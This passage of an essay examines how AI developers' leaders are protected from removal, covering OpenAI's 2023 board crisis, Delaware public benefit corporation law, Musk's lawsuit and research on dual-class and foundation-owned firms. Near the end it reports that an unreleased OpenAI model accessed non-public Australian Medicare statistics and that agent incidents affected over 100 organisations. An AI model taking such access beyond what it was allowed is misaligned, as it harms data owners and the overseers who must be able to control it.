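Others conclude that commercial interests defeated a safeguard that was working as intended. McCauley said she had understood that the nonprofit structure was designed "to resist pressure from investors". But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to OpenAI's staff and then took part in talks about who would sit on the board. Nadella objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, GeekWire reported. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in March 2024.

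Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. His account of his motives is plausible, because Microsoft stood to lose most if the staff joined a competitor and could have accepted either Altman's return or the whole team joining Microsoft. Musk alleged that Microsoft had helped engineer a coup, and the court later dismissed his claims. Microsoft did not need to demand anything, because its offer to hire the team left the directors with little prospect of keeping a functioning company without Altman.

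The employees saw themselves as holding the board to account. They called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast to be safe. Employees see far more of a company's daily work than outside directors do, so a near-unanimous objection from them is evidence that a board may have made a mistake. But OpenAI's employees had not seen Sutskever's memo, and they would have borne much of the financial loss if the company had collapsed.

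Their interests also differed from those of people outside the company. No one in the negotiations represented the public, affected workers or others outside the company exposed to the risks, except to the extent that the directors and the nonprofit's mission did. According to Fortune (2023), Shear said the outcome had "maximized safety" while doing right by everyone involved. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She left after learning in late 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve her team, which studied the risks of advanced AI. By then, the two directors who might have been most likely to question that decision had left the board, though the board's defeat did not necessarily cause the decision.

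### What has changed since 2023

OpenAI no longer depends on Microsoft for all its computing power. It signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon in November 2025, and Microsoft has since agreed to let OpenAI offer its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive, but the 2025 agreement extended it through 2032, so Microsoft could still continue some of OpenAI's work if the staff left.

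It would be much harder now for one company to hire all of OpenAI's employees. Microsoft's $25 billion estimate of the cost was close to a third of OpenAI's valuation in 2023, and the same share of this year's valuation would be more than $250 billion. Employees could still leave for several different competitors, which would do OpenAI as much damage but would be harder to organise over a weekend.

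OpenAI has probably become more dependent on investors as its funding rounds have grown, and anyone thinking of buying shares in a future public offering would want to know who will run the company. The Foundation's directors would have to weigh both against any concerns about Altman.

In March 2024 OpenAI set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, so a future board need not rely on one executive's screenshots for evidence. The hotline would help the board build a case for dismissing a chief executive, but it would not stop employees from leaving over the dismissal.

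Anthropic's trustees would face similar pressures. Google and Amazon are both large investors with their own AI teams and data centres, so either could try to hire Anthropic's staff as Microsoft tried to hire OpenAI's. But neither has the position Microsoft had at OpenAI in 2023, and they compete with each other. Anthropic is also now a listed company, so once its employees are free to trade, they can sell their shares without waiting for a privately arranged sale. But they would also see a leadership dispute lower the share price within minutes.

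The directors whom Anthropic's trust elects have less legal freedom than OpenAI's board had, because they also owe duties to stockholders. They would therefore find it harder than Toner did to argue that the company's destruction could serve its mission.

Either body would face the same problem with secrecy as OpenAI's board did. Directors who consult staff, investors and suppliers before dismissing a chief executive give that person time to organise against the dismissal. If they act without warning, as OpenAI's directors did, they have to win over those groups after the chief executive's allies have begun calling them.

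## What outsiders can enforce in law

When a board will not dismiss a chief executive, or tries and fails, anyone with a recognised legal injury can still sue the AI developer for compensation. It is much harder to change how the developer is run, or who runs it, through the courts, because directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders.

### The duty to balance

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company such as Meta can consider the interests of workers, users or the public only as a way of serving shareholders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed an investor's claim that Meta's directors should also weigh the harm Meta did to its shareholders' other investments.

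Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations, so their directors have a broader duty under section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*. They must weigh the interests of the people the company affects, and its stated public benefit, alongside shareholders' financial interests. Section 362 requires the same balance in managing the company as a whole. The people affected could include a translator who loses work to Claude, or a patient in a hospital that criminals use Claude to attack.

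Neither the translator nor the patient can enforce the duty to balance interests, because under section 365(b) directors do not owe it to them. Under section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce it. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shareholders who together own $2 million of stock can also sue, even if that is less than 2%.

The $2 million alternative makes the threshold far lower at a trillion-dollar company. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) put the company's value at that price at about $1.3 trillion, so 2% would be worth $26 billion. At the same price, 20,583 shares were worth $2 million, and a hundred people could have bought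 them together for just over $20,000 each.

OpenAI is not listed, so its shareholders need the full 2%, worth about $17 billion at the company's March valuation. The Foundation and Microsoft hold that much, but probably few others do. If OpenAI goes public, the requirement will fall to $2 million.

An advocacy group could therefore afford to sue Anthropic's directors. But shareholders who sue on a company's behalf must normally have owned stock when the directors made the disputed decision, so the group would have to buy stock before it knew which decision it wanted to challenge.

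Outsiders also get little information about how directors balance competing interests. Under section 366, a public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and how to measure success. The company does not have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it, though OpenAI has promised the attorneys general that it will publish one every year.

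### How a court reviews the balance

Delaware introduced public benefit corporations in 2013. Nearly two dozen are now listed or planning to list, according to Weil's *Delaware public benefit corporations*. But no Delaware court ruled on their directors' duties until 29 July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026).

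In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook ruled on a dispute at MPower Financing, which lends to international students. MPower ran short of cash in early 2025 and borrowed from two existing lenders. The terms converted its debts to them into stock at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in a 2021 funding round. This would raise the lenders' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of independent directors approved the deal without one.

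Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price for shareholders. Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have this duty, because they must also weigh other people's interests. He then dismissed the suit under section 365(b), which protects directors whose decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The directors would have failed the last condition only if they had agreed to a deal that gave MPower nothing.

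The shareholders conceded that the committee was disinterested but complained that it had not looked hard enough for a better offer. Cook replied that this complaint concerned only their own financial interests, and that to show the directors were uninformed, they also had to address the other interests the directors were supposed to balance. Investors who sue a public benefit corporation therefore now have a reason to mention its treatment of workers or the public, though only in support of their own claims.

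A careful board can probably defeat most such complaints with good records. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, advise boards to show in their minutes that they considered each interest. If Anthropic's directors released a model after discussing the danger to hospitals, the minutes would help them in court, and they would be more exposed if they had never discussed it. Cook also left open whether courts should review a sale of control more strictly and ask whether the directors balanced the interests reasonably.

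Shareholders who won a lawsuit might still get little. Many charters exempt directors from paying damages unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith. Under section 365(c), a director's failure to balance the required interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for the purpose of this exemption, unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict. A court might block a particular decision, but the public benefit provisions do not let it remove a director.

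The same rules protect leaders who want to put the public first. If Anthropic's board delayed a profitable model because it might be dangerous, investors who sued would have to overcome section 365(b) too. The law lets directors favour outsiders but rarely requires them to.

### What attorneys general can do

A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose. The public it serves is usually too large and loosely defined to enforce this, so state attorneys general do it on the public's behalf. They can generally examine a charity's records, challenge a transfer of its assets and sue to make it follow its mission. In serious cases they can ask a judge to remove its leaders. In 2024, after a suit by New York's attorney general, a judge barred Wayne LaPierre, the former head of the National Rifle Association, from any paid position there for ten years. That case concerned misspent money, which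 is easier to prove than a failure to give safety enough weight.

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, and its assets include its stake in OpenAI Group and the Class N stock that lets it choose OpenAI Group's directors. If the Foundation gave up control for too little money or abandoned its mission, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could take it to court. Since outsiders do not elect the Foundation's own directors, a judge may be the only outside authority who could remove them. Their replacements could then dismiss Sam Altman. The attorneys general have not tried to have the Foundation's directors removed, but in 2025 they got OpenAI to change its restructuring without suing.

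No charity controls Anthropic or Meta. Anthropic's trust has a public purpose, but apparently only the company and certain shareholders can enforce it. An attorney general could not enforce Anthropic's duty to balance either, at least as section 367 is worded, because only shareholders can bring a suit of any type over that duty.

Attorneys general can still sue Anthropic or Meta under laws that apply to any business, such as consumer protection laws. These suits usually end in payments or product changes. Delaware's attorney general can also ask a court to revoke a company's charter if the company abuses its powers, but revoking a trillion-dollar company's charter would be so disruptive that its leaders have little reason to expect it.

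People who worry about OpenAI can complain to an attorney general but cannot force one to act. California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, so voters in those two states have a little indirect influence over OpenAI that people elsewhere lack.

### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable mission himself. He had given it $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman. He alleged that they had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a nonprofit into a profitable business. He also accused Microsoft of aiding them.

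Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the restructuring, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). He also wanted OpenAI to pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* put the sum at $150 billion.

Musk's standing, the legal right to bring his claims, was based on his donations. Donors can sometimes sue a charity over its mission, but members of the public generally cannot, even when the mission is to benefit all of humanity. Musk's claims reached trial even though he had donated through an intermediary.

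On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found unanimously, after about 90 minutes, that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. He had three years to bring the charitable-trust claim and two to bring the unjust-enrichment claim, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The jury found that he had known as early as 2021 about the conduct he complained of. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the case.

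The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel of New York University and John Coates of Harvard, had testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit business. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes an appeal as under way, but that appeal is in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

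Musk got further in court than most outsiders could because he had given OpenAI large sums when it was a small nonprofit. Few others did, and any who did would face the same time limits on suing. Musk also owned a competing AI company, xAI, and OpenAI's lawyers called his suit an attempt to sabotage a rival. Removing Altman might have helped xAI even if it didn't make OpenAI more faithful to its mission.

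### New limits on shareholder suits

Shareholder suits can sometimes stop leaders from enriching themselves or extending their control, and the plaintiffs against Meta and Cloudflare hope theirs will. Delaware, Texas and Nevada have all made such suits harder to win.

Delaware law covers Meta, Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI Group. In February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the 2025 amendments on deals with controlling shareholders, including their application to earlier deals (DeSantis, *Major Revision of Delaware General Corporation Law Upheld by Delaware Supreme Court*). If a deal has the approval the amendments require, a court cannot block it or award damages against the controller or directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

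The amendments also narrowed the records shareholders can demand, mainly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. That makes it harder to show that the directors of a public benefit corporation ignored outsiders, because boards write those documents knowing a court may read them.

A 2025 Texas law allows SpaceX to require shareholders to own at least 3% of its shares before they can sue on the company's behalf. Pension officials quoted in Deminor's *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* thought that only Musk was likely to own enough shares to bring such a suit. The law also created presumptions in favour of directors and requires more detailed allegations at the start of a case, according to The Texas Lawbook.

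SpaceX bans shareholder class actions in court as well as in arbitration, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026). If a judge struck down only the arbitration requirement, small investors suing over their own losses would still have to sue one by one. At Anthropic, shareholders need $2 million in shares to sue over how directors balance shareholders' interests against public benefit, but an ordinary suit for breach of duty has no minimum shareholding.

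Nevada makes directors personally liable only for fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law, and in 2025 it narrowed the duties of controlling shareholders. None of the main developers is a Nevada company, although xAI was one before SpaceX bought it. Nevada's rules can still affect these developers, because a founder with most of the votes can threaten to reincorporate a company there, which gives Delaware a reason to be more lenient.

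### Suing over the harm itself

People can sue a company for injuring them without owning shares in it. A parent might claim that a chatbot was a defective product, or a hospital patient might claim that a developer was negligent. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Meta's settlement over children's safety could cost it twelve times as much. Both companies' chief executives, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, kept their jobs after the settlements.

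The company normally pays, so the cost to its leader depends on how much of the company the leader owns. Zuckerberg owns 13.5% of Meta's equity, so his share of an $18 billion payment would be about $2.4 billion before tax. Altman reportedly has no equity in OpenAI, so a similar payment by OpenAI would cost him nothing as a shareholder.

Many people harmed by AI would have no legal claim. A translator whose clients switch to a chatbot has lost income, but losing business to a competitor is not usually a legal wrong. A patient injured when criminals use AI to attack a hospital would have to prove that the developer's carelessness also caused the injury. Courts can order a company to change a product or stop a practice, but they mostly act after someone has been hurt. In a large enough catastrophe, the developer could not pay for the damage, and many victims would be dead and unable to sue.

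### How far each route reaches

The table ranks the routes by the most each could make a protected leader do, starting with giving up the job.

| Route | Who can use it | Developers it reaches | The most it could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit to protect a charity's mission | Attorneys general | OpenAI | New Foundation directors, who could dismiss Altman |
| Suit over charitable donations | Some donors | OpenAI | An order removing leaders, which Musk sought without success |
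| Suit over an injury | People with a recognised legal claim | All | Compensation, or an order to change a product or practice |
| Suit over a leader's self-dealing | Shareholders, who need 3% at SpaceX to sue on its behalf | All | An order blocking or undoing the deal |
| Suit over the duty to balance | Shareholders with 2%, or $2 million of listed stock | Anthropic and OpenAI | An order blocking a decision the board made without considering outsiders |

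A shareholder's self-dealing suit may be worse for a leader personally than an injury suit, but it ranks lower here because it rarely changes how the company treats anyone else. Injury suits are much more common than attempts to remove a charity's leaders, so they may influence everyday decisions more. At Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, people outside the company can't realistically use any of these routes to ask a court for a new chief executive.

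## What other companies show about protected leaders and stakeholders

Courts rarely make a company's leaders put outsiders first, so when investors cannot remove those leaders, how outsiders are treated depends largely on what the leaders choose to do. Most frontier AI developers are too young to have a long record, but takeover laws, supervoting shares and foundation owners have protected leaders at other companies for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

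### Why protection might help outsiders, and why it might not

People who favour protection for outsiders' sake reason as follows:

1. Some decisions that help other people cost shareholders money, such as delaying a profitable AI model for more safety tests.
2. Investors who can replace a company's leaders will press them not to make such decisions.
3. Leaders whom investors cannot replace can ignore that pressure.
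4. Some of these leaders care about more than profit. They may also value the company's mission, its staff or the public.
5. They will therefore sometimes accept lower profits for other people's sake.

Sonnenfeld and Tian defend protecting leaders from removal because they think it supports long-term investment. They argue that founders who sell or give away shares stay committed to the company because most of their wealth, reputation and legacy still depends on it. That should reassure investors more than people outside the company, since a founder with a fortune in the company's stock has a personal reason to protect the share price even when nobody can dismiss him.

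Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, make the opposing case. They want better protection for employees, customers, communities and the environment, but do not think company leaders will provide it voluntarily. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Directors and chief executives gain from a higher share price, through both their pay and their career prospects.
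2. Almost nothing in their pay or careers rewards them for helping anyone else.
3. Permission to help other people leaves those rewards unchanged, so leaders will not do it at shareholders' expense.
4. Leaders with more protection from investors can run the company badly or for their own benefit, which leaves less for everyone.
5. The hope that companies will protect people voluntarily weakens support for laws that would require it.

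Both sides agree that protection gives leaders more freedom. They disagree about whether leaders have a reason to use it for anyone else.

Bebchuk and Tallarita report that, when they wrote, 99% of S&P 500 companies gave their directors substantial stock, and stock made up more than half of directors' pay. They also read the 2019 shareholder filings of 20 large companies, and none mentioned stakeholders' interests as a factor in directors' pay.

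Directors whom investors cannot easily remove may still try to please investors, because they want to serve on other boards. In 1990 Pennsylvania passed takeover protections that companies could decline. According to a study that Bebchuk and Tallarita cite, outside directors who turned down some or all of these protections were three times as likely to gain another board seat within three years as directors who kept them all.

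This evidence mostly concerns ordinary directors and hired executives, and it applies less to founders who control the vote. Mark Zuckerberg does not need to worry about losing his job at Meta or finding another one, though his large stake still gives him a strong interest in the share price. Sam Altman reportedly has no equity in OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of theirs, so they have less reason to put shareholders first, but this does not in itself give them a reason to serve anyone else.

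Defenders of protection can reply that some founders already have that reason, because they started their companies out of concern about AI's dangers. Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt that good intentions are enough, because if they were, companies would not need large pay packages to make executives serve shareholders.

Public promises are weak evidence of a leader's intentions. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, said that its members would lead their companies "for the benefit of all stakeholders". Bebchuk and Tallarita contacted 173 companies whose chief executives had signed the statement and asked who had approved the decision to sign. Only 48 answered, and at 47 of those the board had not voted on it. Boards normally vote on major changes of strategy, so the chief executives probably did not expect to change much. The association's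 president replied that most of the chief executives believed they were already running their companies this way.

### What leaders negotiated for others when they sold their companies

In the 1980s and 1990s, most US states passed constituency statutes, which let directors consider the interests of employees, customers, suppliers and other groups when deciding whether to sell a company. Managers who wanted protection from hostile takeovers had lobbied for these laws. The argument for protecting leaders depends on directors having this freedom, so the statutes make it possible to test how directors use it.

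Bebchuk, Tallarita and Kobi Kastiel examined more than 100 sales of listed companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019. All the companies were in states with constituency statutes. Private equity firms have strong incentives to maximise financial returns, so employees and other groups had particular reason to want protection in the contract. The researchers read the terms of each deal and the account of how the parties negotiated it.

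Shareholders received well above the previous market price for their shares. Directors and executives made money on their own stock, frequently got additional payments and often secured jobs under the new owner. In almost every case, they did nothing to limit the buyer's freedom to dismiss employees. The few contracts with such limits gave employees no right to enforce them. A few buyers promised to keep the headquarters where it was or continue some local charitable work, but these promises were vague, and the people they were meant to help could not enforce them either.

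Colin Mayer, an Oxford professor who favours a broader corporate purpose, suggested that these leaders were following the shareholder-first norms of their time. The researchers looked separately at the most recent deals, made in years when executives talked much more about stakeholders, and found that those deals gave stakeholders no more protection.

The study is strong evidence that leaders who are allowed to help other people often do not, but it is weaker evidence about leaders with secure control. Most directors in a private equity sale are about to lose their seats, and they normally need shareholders to approve the deal. A founder with a majority of the votes could refuse to sell unless the buyer protected the staff, and would not face the consequences of angering other investors. The researchers argue that the need for shareholder approval does not explain their results, but none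 of these directors could ignore a shareholder vote as Zuckerberg can.

In *The Impact of Stakeholder Orientation on Innovation* (2016), Caroline Flammer and Aleksandra Kacperczyk compared companies in states that passed a constituency statute with companies in states that had not, before and after the change. Companies covered by a new statute later produced more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Flammer and Kacperczyk suggest that directors became more willing to experiment and employees more inventive.

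These results are compatible with what happened in the company sales, because new inventions can benefit shareholders too. Leaders could support them without giving up profit to help anyone else. For an AI developer, more innovation could improve safety research, but it could also bring dangerous capabilities sooner.

### Who gained when takeovers became harder

Many states also passed laws in the 1980s that directly restricted hostile takeovers. A company follows the corporate law of the state where it is incorporated, even if its factories are elsewhere, so factories in the same place can have owners subject to different takeover laws. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, 2003) compares such factories.

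After a company gained protection, its workers' wages rose, especially those of white-collar staff. The company closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, and its productivity and profits fell. The two economists concluded that many protected managers wanted a quiet life more than a bigger company. In an earlier study of whole companies, they had estimated that laws giving this protection raised wages by 1–2%.

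This evidence partly supports both arguments about protection. Managers shared some of the investors' money with other people, which one would not expect from Bebchuk and Tallarita's argument. But the people who gained were the company's own employees, whom managers deal with every day and whose discontent can make a manager's life unpleasant. People who might have worked at the new factories gained nothing. The drop in productivity also fits Bebchuk and Tallarita's warning that protected leaders perform worse.

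Engineers and researchers at an AI developer are in the same position as those factory workers. A protected chief executive has good reason to keep them happy because they can threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. A call-centre agent whose employer buys the developer's chatbot can't put that kind of pressure on the developer's managers.

Later research has made the findings of the takeover studies less certain. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry (2018) pointed out that many companies already had other defences against takeovers, and that court rulings changed how much protection each law gave. When they accounted for this, the results of several earlier studies changed substantially. The laws also made takeovers harder but not impossible, whereas a founder with most of the votes can block any takeover.

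### How long chief executives stay at dual-class companies

Both arguments rely on the assumption that unequal votes keep leaders in office. Research on dual-class companies, whose shares carry different numbers of votes, has cast doubt on that assumption.

In *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, Adams and Ferreira (2026) collected data on US companies that went public between 2000 and 2025. The proportion of these companies with unequal voting rights rose from about 10% to about 35% over that period. The researchers estimated how many of the first ten years after listing the chief executive could expect to stay in office, allowing for those still in office when the data ended.

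In *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) studied a narrower group, venture-backed companies that went public between 2002 and 2020. They matched each of 79 dual-class companies with two similar companies that had one vote per share, and used news coverage and other sources to work out why each chief executive left.

| Study | Measure | Dual-class companies | One vote per share |
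|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and Ferreira | Expected years in office during the first ten | 6.24 | 6.53 |
| Aran and colleagues | Median years in office, including departures when a company was sold | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Aran and colleagues | Companies acquired | 16% | 32% |
| Aran and colleagues | Departures that good performance would have prevented | 66% | 59% |

Adams and Ferreira found no meaningful difference in how long chief executives stayed at companies with different kinds of shares. For founders who were chief executives, the difference was only seven weeks. Founders stayed about a year longer than other chief executives, whichever kind of shares their companies had.

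Aran and colleagues found that chief executives of dual-class companies stayed longer, but only because buyers acquired fewer of these companies. Boards replaced chief executives, or chief executives resigned, at about the same rate at both dual-class and other companies. Chief executives also seemed to lose their jobs for poor performance as often at dual-class companies as at others. The difference between 66% and 59% is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample this size.

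Unequal votes might not entrench a leader, according to a theory Ferreira helped develop. When every share has one vote, a founder can normally give up control only by selling a large part of the company, and may hold out for a better price. A founder with supervoting shares can hand over control while keeping most of their financial stake, and so has less reason to resist a more capable successor. The evidence so far is consistent with this theory but does not prove it.

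We can learn little from these averages about founders such as Zuckerberg or Elon Musk. Adams and Ferreira describe a study of US listings from 1988 to 2017 in which the chief executive had less than a tenth of the votes at nearly 60% of dual-class companies. They could confirm only 21 founders who were still chief executive 11 years after a dual-class listing. Zuckerberg is one of very few founders to last that long, having run Meta for the 14 years since it listed.

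Aran and colleagues looked for a link between chief executives' share of the vote and how strongly poor performance affected their chances of keeping the job, and found none. Chief executives with substantial voting power also lost their jobs after poor returns. But companies choose their own share structures, and founders with the strongest prospects may be able to demand the most votes, so neither study can show what effect the votes have.

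If most dual-class chief executives do leave after bad results, unequal votes give them less freedom than either argument assumes, whether to run a company badly for decades or to sacrifice profits for the public. The difference in acquisitions matters little for the largest AI developers, because hardly any buyer could afford a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

Researchers have paid less attention to how dual-class companies treat outsiders. Adams and Ferreira observe that few papers on these companies study anything beyond market value. The exceptions they describe mainly cover boards, debt, financial reporting and shareholder activism, and do not measure layoffs, pollution or harm to customers. Research on the value of dual-class companies as they age is relevant to how long leaders should be protected, but it does not measure these harms either.

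### Founders who left despite having the votes

A founder who cannot lose a vote may still resign. Aran and Pollman describe several who did, and in most cases money mattered at least as much as pressure from outsiders.

Travis Kalanick resigned as Uber's chief executive in 2017 after a series of scandals, including the company's use of software to evade law enforcement. The investors who pushed him out had only 40% of the votes. Employees had also protested about a hostile workplace, and the public had turned against the company.

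Adam Neumann had a majority of the votes at the office-rental company WeWork, but he gave up control after the company had to abandon its public listing in 2019 and needed cash. Banks had lent him hundreds of millions of dollars secured on his WeWork shares, so a fall in their value also threatened his own finances. In exchange for control, the investor SoftBank rescued WeWork, bought most of Neumann's shares and lent him $500 million to repay his debts.

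John Foley and two co-founders together had about 58% of the votes at Peloton, which makes exercise bikes. Foley resigned as chief executive in 2022 after the share price collapsed and an investment fund campaigned against him. He had also borrowed against his shares, and his bank was asking for more collateral, though he denied that this was the main reason he left.

Pinterest is the closest case to employees and the public removing a protected leader. Ben Silbermann resigned as chief executive in 2022 after complaints of racism and sexism, lawsuits and an online walkout by staff. But Pinterest's share price had also fallen by 76%, so it is hard to know whether he would have left over the complaints alone. He stayed on as executive chairman, and he and another co-founder still had a majority of the votes.

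Zuckerberg faced some of the same pressures and stayed. Meta's share price fell by more than half at one point, and the company had a major privacy scandal. Aran and Pollman think Meta's large cash reserves helped him resist the pressure. They conclude that voting control protects a founder better at a profitable company that obeys the law than at one that is losing money and in legal trouble.

Aran and Pollman chose these cases to show that founders with voting control can lose their jobs, so the cases cannot show how often it happens. They do suggest that the most vulnerable AI leaders would be those whose companies need another large investment every year, which makes them more like Foley or Neumann than Zuckerberg. But investors would usually decide whether to provide the money, and they might be content with a chief executive whose models were profitable but dangerous.

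### Companies that foundations control

Supervoting shares usually give power to founders who gain from a higher share price, but in Denmark, foundations with charitable aims control some of the largest companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls a drug maker, and the Carlsberg Foundation controls a brewer. Each owns less than a third of its company but has about three-quarters of the votes. The OpenAI Foundation also owns less than a third of its company, but its control comes from appointing the directors.

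Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that Danish companies with foundation owners replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. Christa Børsting and Thomsen (2017) found that these companies also had better reputations, paid their employees more and kept them longer. These companies may have been different before a foundation took control, since founders who give a business to a charity may already have treated their staff unusually well.

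Employees were again among those who gained most. The public also benefits from the grants that foundations make with their dividends, such as the Novo Nordisk Foundation's funding of medical research. But even large grants don't necessarily make the company itself more careful, and they depend on its profits.

A foundation can also act quickly against a company's leaders. Novo Nordisk replaced its chief executive in 2025, after its share price fell sharply and competitors took some of its weight-loss drug market. The new chief executive announced about 9,000 job cuts. The company's foundation then disagreed with the board about how many directors to replace, and the chair and all the independent directors left. The foundation's chair became chair of the board.

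Among Novo Nordisk's investors, therefore, only the foundation could remove its leaders. But the foundation intervened because of the company's commercial performance, and this did not save the jobs. OpenAI's Foundation would find it harder to act so decisively, because it shares most of its directors with the company.

### Why AI developers may be different

Bebchuk and Tallarita extend their doubts to public benefit corporations, because shareholders usually elect the directors of those companies too. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body with a public purpose that chooses most or all of the directors, while Meta and SpaceX do not. Directors chosen this way could lose their seats for neglecting the mission, so they have a reason to take it seriously that directors in the company-sale study lacked. That reason is weaker if the trustees or the Foundation are unlikely to remove them.

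The possible size of the harm also limits the comparison. Aran and Pollman explain why a sensible investor might accept a founder who cannot be voted out. The investor loses at most the money invested if the founder fails, but may make many times that amount if the founder succeeds. An investor in many such companies can afford several failures. This reasoning does not work for people outside the company. They could lose far more in a catastrophic AI accident than any investor can lose on a failed company, and they may receive little of the profit if the company succeeds.

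The pressures that remove protected founders may also come too late to prevent harm. Foley left after Peloton's share price collapsed, and Kalanick left after the scandals at Uber became public. An AI developer taking serious safety risks could have a rising share price until something went wrong.

Studies of this size are unlikely to detect an effect on rare disasters. Suppose protecting a leader doubled a company's chance of causing a disaster, from one in 1,000 each year to two in 1,000. Among 79 companies over ten years, the expected number of disasters would rise from about 0.8 to 1.6, a difference researchers could not distinguish from chance.

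Catastrophic risk gives AI leaders a motive for caution that Bebchuk and Tallarita's account of pay and careers leaves out. A chief executive can lay off thousands of people and keep his own job, but a large enough AI catastrophe could kill him and his family. He may still underestimate the danger, or expect a competitor to build the same system if he holds back. Supervoting shares let a leader ignore investors who object to a delay, but they don't stop a competitor from releasing its model first.

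## What protected AI leaders have done for people outside

Protection from investors matters to outsiders only if it changes what a company's leaders do. Promises are weak evidence of such a change, so it is more useful to compare decisions in which a developer gave up money or time, or avoided doing so at someone else's expense. The main developers made several such decisions in 2026, usually under pressure from governments or competitors.

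### The public

Meta opposed shareholder proposals on child safety for years, and Mark Zuckerberg's votes guaranteed that they failed. State attorneys general had more success by suing the company. *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) traces the case to 2023, when 29 of them accused Meta of misleading the public about the risks of Facebook and Instagram to young people. Others joined later. Meta denied the allegations but settled in August 2026, during the second week of the trial.

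According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), the settlement limits users under 18 to two hours a day by default and blocks their access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift these limits. Meta must also appoint an independent auditor who can speak directly to the attorneys general.

Some of the terms depend on Meta's competitors. The daily limit for teenagers would fall to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap took similar steps. Meta put its maximum payment at about $18 billion, but $5.3 billion of that depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar measures and making their own payments. The other $12.7 billion, spread evenly over ten years, would cost Meta about $1.3 billion a year, less than 0.1% of Meta's value in spring 2026.

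Zuckerberg's votes protected Meta from investors who raised concerns about child safety, but did not prevent a trial. His votes may not have caused the long delay, because most other investors also voted against the child-safety proposal in 2026. A company that fears losing teenagers to TikTok has a commercial reason to resist such limits, even if shareholders can remove its chief executive.

The clearest example at OpenAI is its slow disclosure of a security breach. On 18 June 2026, one of its unreleased models accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach in August but told the government only on 10 September, 84 days after it occurred, by emailing a publicly available address. OpenAI said the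 model had not accessed personal health records.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI therefore disclosed a breach it might have been able to hide, though late. Sam Altman declined to appear at the hearing.

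OpenAI acted faster after the breach became public. It told the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day looking for more incidents. The OpenAI Foundation's power over the company did not change during this time, so it cannot explain the improvement. The Australian government's public anger is a more likely cause.

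### Affected workers

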